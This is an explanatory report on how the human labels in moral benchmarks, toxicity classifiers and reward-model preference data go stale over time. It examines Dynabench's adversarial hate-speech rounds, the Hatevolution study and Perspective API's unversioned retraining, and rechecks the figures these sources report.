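# Timestamping, versioning and refreshing moral benchmarks and reward-model data

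## What goes out of date in moral test sets and preference data

Developers of AI language models use recorded human judgements to teach models how to behave and to test whether they do. People mark an online comment as toxic or harmless, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Each recorded judgement is a label. It comes from one group of people following one set of instructions in a particular month, but developers go on using it for years, while opinions about what is acceptable shift and words pick up new meanings. A label is stale if a comparable group, asked the same question today, would no longer give it. Timestamping means storing the date of each label, which may be years later than the date of the text it describes. Versioning means numbering each release of a dataset, so that readers can tell which release a score is based on. Refreshing means changing the labels themselves.

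### Where human labels enter

A moral benchmark is a test with an answer key. ETHICS, which researchers still build on in 2026, has five parts: commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. In the commonsense part, a model labels each described action "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", and its score is the share of labels that match the key. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) takes its items from ETHICS but reports only its own annotators' judgements.

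A few people can decide a test's answer key. For 200 sentence pairs in *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), three of the paper's co-authors, all computer scientists in the United States, decided whether a small edit, such as changing a crushed snail to a crushed mosquito, reverses the moral verdict. They split two to one on seven pairs, and the majority's answer was recorded as correct. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test in which models pick the right moral for a fable, the researchers replaced morals "reflecting outdated values" before release. That updated the key to 2025, and it will need updating again later.

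Preference data records which of two model responses a person preferred. In the usual procedure, as Lambert describes it in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a labeller sees a prompt and two responses and marks a preference on a scale of perhaps five or eight steps. The developer then keeps only which response was chosen and which was rejected. The chosen response is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

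A reward model is a model that developers train on such pairs until it can score responses that nobody has labelled. They then use the scores to train or judge other models. The standard recipe comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, single numbers that the model gives to two responses to the same prompt. The right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% probability of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

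The formula has no term for the date. Suppose 100 people compared A and B in 2019 and 80 preferred A, and another 100 compared them in 2026 and only 30 did. Fitting the pooled data gives a 55% chance of preferring A, or a reward difference of about 0.2, which describes neither year. The fit would be the same if the two groups had disagreed on the same day. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, lists drift "during and after labeling" among the reasons the classical theory of utility, which would justify a single fixed score, does not hold for human feedback.

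A safety classifier, a model that flags text as harmful, toxic or against a policy, learns from labels that depend on the question the labellers were asked. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) used a classifier whose training labels marked messages "not OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". It flagged a chatbot's remark that it preferred whiskey to wine. They guessed that the classifier was reacting to talk of alcohol with a stranger, who might be under age. The flag is a mistake if the classifier is meant to detect toxicity, but it is at least arguable given the question the labellers answered.

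Benchmarks use labels to score a model's answers. Labels are also used to train reward models and classifiers, and usually to test them.

### Four kinds of change

Norm drift is change over time in what people judge acceptable, while the text and its meaning stay the same. Since 2001, the polling firm Gallup (2026) has asked American adults whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable or morally wrong. The share answering "acceptable" was 40% in 2001, 71% in 2022 and 62% in May 2026. Gallup changed its wording from "homosexual behavior" in the first years to the present phrase, but the wording has been constant since 2009, and acceptance still rose from 49% that year to 71% in 2022. A benchmark maker who went by the larger share would have labeled these relations "wrong" in 2007, on a margin of two points, and "acceptable" in 2010. In 2008 the two answers tied at 48%, and a yes-or-no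 label would not record how close the split was.

Language drift is change in words, meanings and topics while the standard of judgement stays the same. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which meant ham and became a political insult. The old sense often survives beside the new one, as with "snowflake". That word and others like it led Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, to compile a lexicon of 19 everyday terms with both a literal and a derogatory sense. A sentence containing such a word may need a new label even though nobody's view of insults has changed.

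How much this matters in practice is harder to measure than the examples suggest. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best, GPT-4o, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022, on a measure (F1) that penalises both misses and false alarms. Part of that fall came from hateful posts becoming rarer in the sample, which lowers F1 even if a model's rates of hits and false alarms stay the same. The hateful share fell from about half to under a third, which can be calculated from the non-hateful scores of one small model that called nothing hateful. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to roughly 0.63. The rest of the fall may be due to language drift, norm drift or new topics, which the study does not try to separate.

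Labels also change when the annotators change, or when similar annotators get different instructions. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 American annotators label the same 3,000 tweets in November and December 2022, assigning each annotator at random to one of five screen layouts. Annotators who saw all the options on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who labelled a whole batch for hate speech before going back through it for offensive language marked 33.5%. Models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. Answers also vary with age. Gallup found in May 2026 that 81% of Americans aged 18 to 34 accepted gay or lesbian relations, against 48% of those aged 55 and over. That 33-point gap is slightly wider than the rise in acceptance between 2001 and 2022, so switching to a labelling contractor with a younger workforce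 could produce what looks like two decades of moral change.

Finally, the measuring tool can change. Most research on toxic online conversation has used Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer that closes at the end of 2026, and large language models are taking its place. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the question and definitions that crowd workers had used on 1.25 million news comments. Haiku labeled 22% of the comments toxic, compared with 7.6% for the crowd. Among comments that the crowd thought harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, while a single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%. A team that switched from the crowd to Haiku halfway through a long series would see measured toxicity nearly triple, with the increase concentrated in replies, where people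 address each other.

All of these have the same result, an item with one label in the old file and a different label in the new one. So does plain inconsistency. People sometimes answer the same item differently after a short interval, which is called retest disagreement. Machines do this too. When Yue and Vance ran Haiku a second time on a sample of the comments, 2.4% of its flags changed. To show norm drift, a researcher therefore needs the same texts, a comparable group of people, the same instructions and an estimate of retest disagreement. The researcher also needs to know when the first labels were made, which is often impossible to find out. Di Bonaventura and colleagues list four established hate-speech benchmarks, none of which has timestamps.

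### A test with 60 reversed answers

A hypothetical moral test has 1,000 items, each with two possible answers, and a key that records judgements from some years ago. Judgement has since reversed on 60 of the items. A model that follows present norms perfectly disagrees with the key on those 60 and scores 94%, while a model that still follows the old norms perfectly scores 100%.

If the frozen model errs at random on 5% of the items, it scores 95% on the old key, still one point ahead of the perfect model. Against a key of present judgements it would score 89.6%, more than ten points behind, because it is right on 893 of the 940 unchanged items but only 3 of the 60 reversed ones, where its error happens to match today's answer. A model can score above 94% on the old test only by agreeing with stale labels, so the damage is worst on a test that models have nearly solved, where small gaps decide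 the ranking.

Errors in the answer key can at least be checked, because the key is stored in a file. Anyone can list the items on which a strong model disagrees with the key, read them, and ask people to judge them again.

Suppose that 6% of the judgements in a reward model's training data are also stale. Training on them makes small adjustments throughout the model, which then applies the old standard to prompts that no labeller saw. Developers usually test the finished model on a held-back part of the same dataset, but this doesn't reveal the problem because that part contains the same stale labels. The reward model that best reproduces the old norms gets the highest score, while one that followed present norms would lose six points and look worse.

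Reading the training pairs helps less than reading a test, because a pair does not record the reason for the labeller's choice. A person who preferred response B may have agreed with its moral view or liked that it was short. Lambert points out that a reward model compresses honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length into one number, along with the labeller's culture and the interface they worked in. Outsiders mostly cannot read the pairs. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

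Developers do have a commercial reason to keep buying new comparisons, apart from any change in norms, because preference data is most useful when the responses in it come from the current family of models. They generally don't disclose whether they also discard the old comparisons.

### The warnings of 2021

Two papers raised this concern in 2021. Dinan and colleagues, writing about chatbots that learn from online dialogue, argued that researchers need to revisit benchmarks often because facts and moral standards change. They recommended evolving benchmarks such as Dynabench, for which people write new examples against current models. They added that most language models are static and cannot represent a change in values, and that tools for checking safety have the same problem. For example, a word list or classifier from before 2020 does not reflect the associations that "coronavirus" later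 gained. They also described a chatbot that recommends going out to meet friends, which was good advice until lockdown laws forbade it. This example fits norm drift only loosely, because the circumstances changed much more than the underlying value of not endangering people. A label from the spring of 2020 would also have gone out of date when the restrictions ended.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that social movements produce new norms and language, and that technology built on a language model trained on older text "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". They called this value-lock. Their example was #MeToo, which changed what many people count as sexually inappropriate behaviour, so any algorithmic definition of it will agree with some views and clash with others. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain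 their models often enough to keep up. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, might work instead, but only with text carefully chosen to reflect the new views.

Both papers argue from examples, and neither measured how many labels had gone stale. The concept of value-lock also depends on the assumption that older views are less inclusive. That assumption matched American opinion on same-sex relations in 2021 but has matched it less well since. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that acceptance is 21 points lower than in 2022 among Republicans and has not meaningfully changed among Democrats. A team that re-collected its labels in 2026 would get less accepting ones than in 2022. Keeping labels current and keeping them inclusive are therefore separate aims, and a developer who refreshes a dataset has to decide which aim to pursue and whose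 present judgement counts. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) notes that AI systems may also influence how a society's preferences shift. If they do, fresh labels partly reflect the previous generation of models.

The remedies tried so far vary widely in how much work they take. Dating the labels and versioning the releases take little work. They correct nothing by themselves, but without them nobody can tell old from new. Retiring a benchmark means formally notifying researchers that they should stop using all or part of it for new evaluations. Re-collecting means paying people to judge the old items again. Adding adversarial rounds extends a test with examples that people write to fool the current model. Weighting by age keeps the old labels in training but counts recent ones more. The most drastic remedy replaces the labels with a written policy that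 a classifier reads each time it judges a text, so an update means editing the policy.

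## Dynabench: new hate-speech examples written against current models

Dinan and colleagues warned in 2021 that benchmarks go out of date, and Dynabench was one of the remedies they recommended. It is a website where people try to write texts that a live model will misjudge but another person will judge correctly. Facebook's AI research lab built it with several universities. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) explained in *Dynabench* that models were reaching human scores on new benchmarks within a few years, yet still failed on simple examples from outside the test. The builders therefore wanted a test that gets harder as models improve. The hate-speech task is the best place to check whether such a test also keeps human judgements current.

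### The collection loop

An annotator types a text and labels it as hateful or not. The model immediately classifies the text, and the annotator sees the result. The text has fooled the model if the model disagrees with the annotator and other people agree with the annotator. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran the hate-speech rounds in *Learning from the Worst*. In the first round, one other annotator checked each text. From the second round on, three to five people checked each original text that had fooled the model, and experts settled disputed cases. After each round, the team retrained the model on the earlier data plus the new texts, and annotators worked against the retrained model in the next round.

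Half of the texts in the last three rounds were small edits of the other half. The annotator changed as little as possible while reversing the label, for example by redirecting an attack from black people to "the local council", or by adding a negation, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Pairs like these discourage a model from flagging every text that names a minority. Annotators wrote the edits without seeing the model's answers, and one other person checked each edit.

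In principle, this loop could catch norm drift. Suppose it runs for twenty years, and in that time most people stop objecting to some kind of remark. The old model flags a new example as hateful, the checkers agree with the writer that it isn't, and the text enters the training data labeled "not hateful". But the project's files would record only that the model had made an error, not whether the norm had changed, a word had changed its meaning, or the model was bad at sarcasm.

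For this to work, the rounds have to be years apart and the annotators have to judge by present norms. The hate-speech project met neither condition. Its 20 annotators finished all four rounds in four months. They applied a written definition of hate, "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", which Vidgen and colleagues took from a 2012 paper, and the instructions excluded attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals. Annotators who disagreed with that exclusion were supposed to follow it anyway. The team also added detail to the guidelines after each round, so differences between the labels in rounds one and four could come from the instructions.

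### Four rounds in four months

Before the first round, the team trained a starting model on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets of hateful and toxic text. The model was RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often used for classification at the time. The annotators then collected 41,255 texts of their own, 54% of them hateful.

| Round | Texts | Fooled the model | Hateful texts the model missed | Harmless texts it flagged |
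|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The paper's table and running text list the last two figures for round one in opposite orders. This report uses the table's order, which must be right because about 65% of the round-one texts were hateful and only that order produces the total of 54.7%.

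The model became about half as easy to fool. After round two, it still missed hateful texts about as often as before, and the later gains came from fewer false alarms. The annotators were also getting better at writing difficult examples. They had no advice about the model's weaknesses in round one, worked from a list of known weaknesses in round two, and took inspiration from real hate forums in rounds three and four. A constant error rate on harder examples would mean that the model had improved.

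Test scores also improved. Vidgen and colleagues used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and for harmless texts. On the round-four test set, the starting model scored 61 out of 100 and the model that annotators attacked in that round scored 76. On HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 short test cases, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, while Google's Perspective API scored 77%. HateCheck is not fully independent evidence, because its test cases cover much the same weaknesses as the list that guided round two, as Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge.

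The checkers agreed less as the texts became more realistic, partly because annotators wrote more veiled hostility and fewer open insults. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82 in round two, 0.55 in round three and 0.52 in round four. Trained people therefore also disagreed about some of the texts that fooled the later models.

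Every later model was also trained on the 11 old datasets. The team gave the new material more influence by repeating each round-one text five times and each round-two text a hundred times, the mixture that worked best on data held back for tuning. Four fifths of each round went into training, so the training data contained roughly 800,000 copies of round-two texts alongside the 469,000 old entries. Nobody removed or relabelled any old entries. Some of the old datasets date from 2016 and 2017, and any labels in them that had become outdated were still in the training data in round four.

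### Objections and replies

Texts written to fool a model may not resemble what people write elsewhere. In round two, some annotators produced unrealistic texts to satisfy their assignments, and others filled in templates, changing only the name of the group. The team then banned templates. It also found that the model had been learning the habits of individual annotators, since its scores fell substantially on texts by people whose work was not in its training data. Kiela and colleagues accept that adversarial texts can differ from ordinary ones, and cite an experiment in which training a question-answering system on adversarial questions alone made it worse at ordinary questions, while training on both kinds did not. They recommend using both kinds of data in training and testing.

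The examples also depend on the model people were trying to fool. All four hate-speech rounds used RoBERTa, so the collection shows the weak points of one 2019 design. Kiela and colleagues propose putting several different models in the loop. They say "we can't" account for models that nobody has built yet, but hope that current models taken together are close enough to them.

This dependence makes rankings doubtful, because the order of two models can change with the round used to test them. *Adversarially constructed evaluation sets are more challenging, but may not be fair*, a 2022 workshop paper by Phang, Chen and colleagues, makes this complaint. On the round-one hate-speech test set, the starting model scored 45, slightly worse than a coin flip, because people had written those texts to defeat it. The next model, which had trained on other texts from that round, scored 90. On the round-three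 test set, which annotators wrote against a third model, the starting model scored 66 and the second model 63.

Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on every round and on good fixed benchmarks, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They compare this to software testing, where developers keep old tests after writing new ones. The comparison works for grammar or logic but not for moral labels. A program should still pass its old tests, but a model that follows present norms should fail any old item whose label is out of date. Keeping every round is therefore safe only if someone rechecks the old labels.

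Another objection is that adversarial examples cost more to collect. Kiela and colleagues estimate that writing and checking one costs about $1.00 for a task on logical relations between sentences, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets of the same type. The cost rises as models improve, because more attempts fail to fool them. They reply that a harder test may also last longer. It may plausibly stay difficult for longer, but the added difficulty does not keep its labels valid for longer.

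### What more rounds can achieve

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether models keep improving if the rounds continue. Their mathematical model makes assumptions that favor the procedure. Each item has one true label that never changes. In each round, developers produce a classifier that errs on at most a share ε of the current data, and annotators then find all its errors. The next round's data gives equal weight to the original data and each set of errors found so far. At the end, each item gets the label chosen by a majority of the classifiers.

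A majority vote of the classifiers from three rounds can be much more accurate than one classifier, because the three share few errors. If ε is 1% and the original data represents the real task, the first classifier errs on up to 1% of items. These errors make up half of the second round's data, so a second classifier that errs on 1% of that mixture can repeat at most 2% of them, or 0.02% of all items. It may err on up to 2% of all items, since the original data is only the other half of the mixture. In the third round each part is a third of the mixture, so the third classifier can share errors with the first on at most 0.03% of items and with the second on at most 0.06%. The majority is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so these overlaps limit its errors to 0.11% of items. In general the bound is a multiple of ε², whereas one round guarantees only ε.

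Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error below that order of magnitude. For any number of rounds and any way of weighting them, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the majority vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of items. This happens because of forgetting, as every new set of errors shrinks the share of the older ones. With an ε of 5%, once the data has 20 equal parts, a classifier can get one whole part wrong and still meet its target.

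This is a worst case, and later rounds may help a good deal in practice because the bounds are far apart. At an ε of 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of items after three rounds, while the constructed case guarantees an error of at least 0.00125%. In simulations on a standard image dataset and a standard sentence-pair dataset, however, the error levelled off above zero even though a perfect solution existed. Shirali and colleagues also describe a nested design that improves the bound to a multiple of ε³, but it requires nine rounds in a fixed order.

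In the hate-speech data, the share of texts that fooled the model barely changed between rounds three and four, but this is weak evidence for the theory. The annotators changed their methods from round to round, and Vidgen and colleagues used only the newest model, whereas the theory assumes a vote among models.

Another result matters more for moral judgements. Suppose people disagree so much about 10% of items that the labels are no better than coin flips. A model will be wrong on half of these, or 5% of all items. If its errors on the other items make up at most 2% of the total, at least five sevenths (71%) of the errors that annotators find will be disputed items, although these were only a tenth of the original data. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version, in which disputed items come to fill a substantial, fixed share of the data over a limited number of rounds. Models trained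 on that data get worse at the ordinary cases.

A changing norm produces this kind of item. If the pool contains an older label that contradicts a newer one, no classifier can satisfy both, and the loop will keep returning to the subject as if the model were weak there. The theory cannot be used to estimate how serious this would be, because it assumes true labels stay fixed.

### A dynamic benchmark that stopped moving

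Facebook's parent company, Meta, passed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its benchmarks of computing speed, in 2022. MLCommons has used the platform for other contests, such as Adversarial Nibbler, in which people look for harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures.

Vidgen and colleagues wrote that they were already collecting further rounds of hate speech, but the test other researchers use appears to have stayed at four rounds. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran a Dynabench test of 4,120 texts in 2025. That is about a tenth of the dataset's 41,255 texts, the share Vidgen and colleagues had set aside for testing. *Hatevolution* calls Dynabench the only dynamic hate-speech benchmark but classes it with the static ones. The numbers of the rounds serve as version numbers, but they do not show that all four rounds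 come from the same few months of 2020.

### Testing the Dynabench models on dated posts

*Hatevolution* is also the most direct test of whether adversarial rounds help a model stay accurate over time. Its 20 models include the four that annotators attacked in the four hate-speech rounds. On Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, the models from rounds 1 to 4 had average macro F1 scores of 0.598, 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592, respectively. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that dynamic adversarial training does not make models more robust to change.

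The round-one model's HateCheck score in *Hatevolution*, 0.62, fits the 60% that Vidgen and colleagues reported for their starting model, and the other three scores fit those reported for its successors. So the round-one model, the best of the four, was trained on the 11 old datasets and no Dynabench texts. This makes the result look worse for Dynabench, since any amount of adversarial training seems to have lowered performance, though the round-one model led the round-four model by about half a point out of 100. On hateful posts alone, the round-four model did better in three of the six years.

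A more serious difficulty is that the models almost certainly read posts machine-translated into English, mostly from Indonesian. The posts come from Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, who collected 15,000 Reddit comments from forums connected with Singapore and its neighbours and deliberately filtered out English. About 81% of the comments are in Indonesian and 11% in Malay. Di Bonaventura and colleagues say they used the English version, with 3,000 posts. The only English version Haber and colleagues describe is a Google translation, and their test set has 3,000 comments. Translated posts can show changes of topic, but they are poor evidence of changes in English, such as the new meaning of "gammon", an example Di Bonaventura and colleagues take from McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022),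 in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*.

The labels also mark "online attacks" rather than hate speech, meaning anger, aggression or malice directed at an identifiable target. Of the 945 attacks in the test set, 679 are aimed at individuals and only 81 at social groups. The Dynabench rounds taught models to flag abuse of groups but not other insults. A model that learned this well would miss most of the attacks on individuals and lose points. GPT-4o and the other chat models had to choose between "respectful" and "toxic", which is closer to what the labels record. The old datasets used to train the starting model also covered toxicity in general, which may be why that model beat its successors.

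Haber and colleagues gathered comments written up to August 31, 2022. Their 14 annotators then labelled all of them under one set of guidelines, in time for publication in July 2023. Because the same team judged posts from 2017 and 2022 by a single standard, any difference between the years comes from the posts. The experiment can therefore measure language drift or a change of topics, but not norm drift.

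### Did the models get worse at all?

Most models scored lower on hateful posts from later years. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that the models rely on older meanings of words, but part of the drop comes from the shrinking share of hateful posts. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged posts, divided by the number of hateful posts plus the number of flagged posts, so false alarms lower the score more when hateful posts are rare.

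The small model, FLAN-T5-small, called every post harmless, so its F1 on harmless posts equals 2q/(1 + q), where q is the share of harmless posts. That F1 was 0.671 for 2017, so about 50% of the posts were hateful, and 0.828 for 2022, so about 29% were. A classifier that caught 75% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 25% of the others in both years would see its F1 on hateful posts fall from 0.75 to about 0.64, only because the share of hateful posts fell.

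The other models' scores allow a more exact reconstruction. A sample of 60 attacks and 60 other posts for 2017, and one of 215 attacks and 504 other posts for 2022, reproduce to four decimals what *Hatevolution* reports for GPT-4o, Perspective API and the four Dynabench models. The same arithmetic gives each model's actual rates:

| Model | Attacks caught, 2017 | Attacks caught, 2022 | Other posts flagged, 2017 | Other posts flagged, 2022 |
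|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 30% | 36% |
| Perspective API | 35% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Dynabench, round one | 27% | 23% | 0% | 6% |
| Dynabench, round two | 25% | 34% | 12% | 19% |
| Dynabench, round three | 22% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Dynabench, round four | 37% | 29% | 8% | 13% |

GPT-4o caught the same share of attacks in both years. About three quarters of the fall in its F1 came from the changed mix of posts, and the rest from extra false alarms. Its false-alarm rate rose from 30% to 36%, which is well within sampling error because the 2017 data had only 60 harmless posts. False alarms rose for all six models, but they all judged the same 60 posts, so this is much weaker evidence than six separate samples would be. Among the Dynabench models, two caught a larger share of attacks in 2022 and two caught a smaller share. There may be some real decline, but it is far smaller than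 the fall in yearly F1 scores.

We also can't infer much about Reddit from the changing mix of comments. Haber and colleagues found most of their comments by searching for abusive words or using a model to select informative cases, and drew only 1,000 of the 15,000 at random. The share of attacks in the full set fell from 52% in 2017 to 39% in 2022, but these selection methods could have caused some or all of that drop.

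### Whether static scores predict dated ones

The main claim of *Hatevolution* is that models that do well on static benchmarks do not do well on evolving language. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked their 20 models on four static benchmarks, including Dynabench, and compared each ranking with the results of two experiments. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They report values from −0.28 to −0.15 for the experiment on dated posts, and from −0.31 to 0.19 for the one on sentences with new words.

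All eight 90% confidence intervals the paper gives for these numbers include zero, so 20 models are too few to tell a weak negative relation from no relation or a weak positive one.

For the dated posts, the coefficients that *Hatevolution* reports do not match its own tables of scores. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between their ranks. With HateCheck as the static benchmark, S is 396 for the 20 models, which gives a coefficient of +0.70. The coefficient is also +0.70 for Dynabench, +0.75 for HateXplain and +0.66 for the Implicit Hate Corpus. By the paper's own method, the 90% interval around 0.70 runs from 0.44 to 0.85. Comparisons between static benchmarks have the same problem. *Hatevolution* reports a coefficient of 0.39 between HateCheck and Dynabench, but its tables give 0.93. The mistake seems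 to be in how the coefficients were calculated.

In the corrected figures, a model's rank on an undated benchmark predicts its rank on the dated posts fairly well, largely because the small, weak models do badly everywhere. The main exceptions are the Dynabench models from rounds two, three and four, which rank in the top three on both HateCheck and Dynabench but ninth to eleventh on the dated posts. For each benchmark, these three models account for nearly half of the disagreement between its ranking and the ranking on the dated posts. They had an advantage on Dynabench's own test set, and their narrow definition of hate put them at a disadvantage on posts labelled for personal attacks, but neither effect has to do with time.

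The other experiment tests new vocabulary with 341 pairs of sentences that differ in one expression. The second sentence in each pair uses a word or phrase that became current between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid". The meaning stays the same, so a model's verdict should not change. The Dynabench model from round one changed its verdict on 3.5% of the pairs (about 12) and the one from round four on 6.5% (about 22). GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4%. The measure counts every change as a failure, including one that corrects a wrong answer. OpenAI's Moderation API gave all the sentences the same label, and its score implies that only about 21 of the 341 pairs were hateful. The experiment isolates one kind of language drift, which the dated posts could not do, but it has too few hateful sentences to show whether a model still recognises hate expressed in new words.

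So *Hatevolution* does not settle whether adversarial rounds help against drift. A better test would take English posts from several years, label them under the definition of hate that the models learned, and keep the share of hateful posts the same in every year.

### When machines write the new items

Human annotators are slow, and Vidgen and colleagues paid theirs £16 an hour. Some newer projects use language models to write the test items. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) test systems that detect harmful content on texts written by a model playing a range of simulated people. They report that these texts are as varied in language and topic as those in datasets compiled by humans.

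Value Compass Benchmarks, a platform Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, applies the idea to values. A model writes new questions as the tested models improve, because a fixed set becomes uninformative once models have seen it in training or have all learned the same safe answers. The platform describes each model's answers in terms of value systems from social science, such as psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic human values.

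This kind of refreshing can help with memorised questions and with tests that have become too easy. It can also add new topics and words, if the model writing the items has learned them. But more varied items do not show that people today would agree with the labels. What a model treats as harmful depends on its training, including human labels collected before its release. If a model trained on labels from 2022 both writes and marks a test in 2026, the items are new but the standard for marking them dates from 2022. Some tests describe a model's values without marking answers right or wrong, so they have no answer key to become outdated. However, someone still defined those values at some date, and the model that identifies them in answers learned to do so from older examples.

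The hate-speech rounds were better in this respect because people checked the labels, but those people applied a definition from 2012. New items reflect a new human standard only if people judge them afresh and can depart from the old definition. For a machine-written test, it would be enough at first to have a comparable group of people label a random sample by their own judgement. The developers would store the date of those labels separately from the date of the items. If the people then disagreed with the model more than they disagreed with each other, the developers would know that the new test still used an old or a mistaken standard.

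## Perspective API: a toxicity scale that changed without version numbers

In the Dynabench rounds, the examples changed and people checked the labels, whereas Perspective API, Google's free online toxicity scorer, supplied labels from a model that itself changed. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, retrained the model from time to time. Users could get only the current model and had no version number to record with a score.

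### What the score meant

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 to help websites sort reader comments. The API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The model scores each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and separately for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, the service let the New York Times allow comments on three times as many articles, and clients came to use it almost two billion times a day.

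The model learned from comments that people had labelled. Jigsaw has published some data of this kind. Its *Research* page lists about 160,000 Wikipedia comments rated by 5,000 crowd workers and about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a platform that shut down in 2017. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later model that first learned the language of online forums from a collection of about 4.6 billion messages and general web text. It then trained on 38 million records from comments that clients had sent to the service and human annotators had labelled for toxicity. Neither the page nor the paper dates the labels, so outsiders can't tell whether a retrained model had learned from fresh judgements or old ones.

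*Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* reports that when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the study's participants agreed, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of readers would object. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, explain that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half of the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on any real website. They also found that the labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it might drive people away, while the public definition requires both. Researchers usually turned the score into a yes or no by choosing a cut-off, often 0.5 and sometimes 0.7.

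### One tool for labels, filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as one of the systems under study, and 18 critiqued it. The rest used it as a measuring tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to grade the models' output. The first author sorted all the papers by hand. When a language model was used to check the sorting, its labels for type of use matched in only 80% of cases, so the totals are more reliable than the split between uses.

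Researchers labelled datasets with Perspective scores, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective. Developers also ran Perspective over the web text they had gathered for training and removed whatever it flagged, as Google and DeepMind have reported doing.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that using Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting models hid the tool's mistakes. Perspective too often flagged African-American English and harmless remarks by or about gay people. A filter based on it removes such text, and a model trained on what remains will write less of it. Perspective then scores that model well, partly because the model avoids language that was never toxic. A different evaluation tool might have detected the loss of this harmless language.

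When Jigsaw retrained Perspective to correct a false alarm, new scores improved, but text that developers had already filtered out was still missing from their data, and datasets labelled with the old scores kept their labels. The filtered and labelled data therefore still reflected old versions of Perspective long after Jigsaw had replaced them.

### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence of what the updates did. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, they resubmitted texts with published scores to Perspective and compared the new scores with the published ones.

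Their main example was RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 test that measures how often a language model continues a sentence in a toxic way. Its makers used Perspective to pick about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They split each sentence into an opening, used as the prompt, and a continuation, and scored both. The tested model writes its own continuation of each prompt, which Perspective then scores.

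| | Scores from 2020 | Scores from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Other prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The final version of the paper, from December 2023, still reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure. The counts in the table give a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it.

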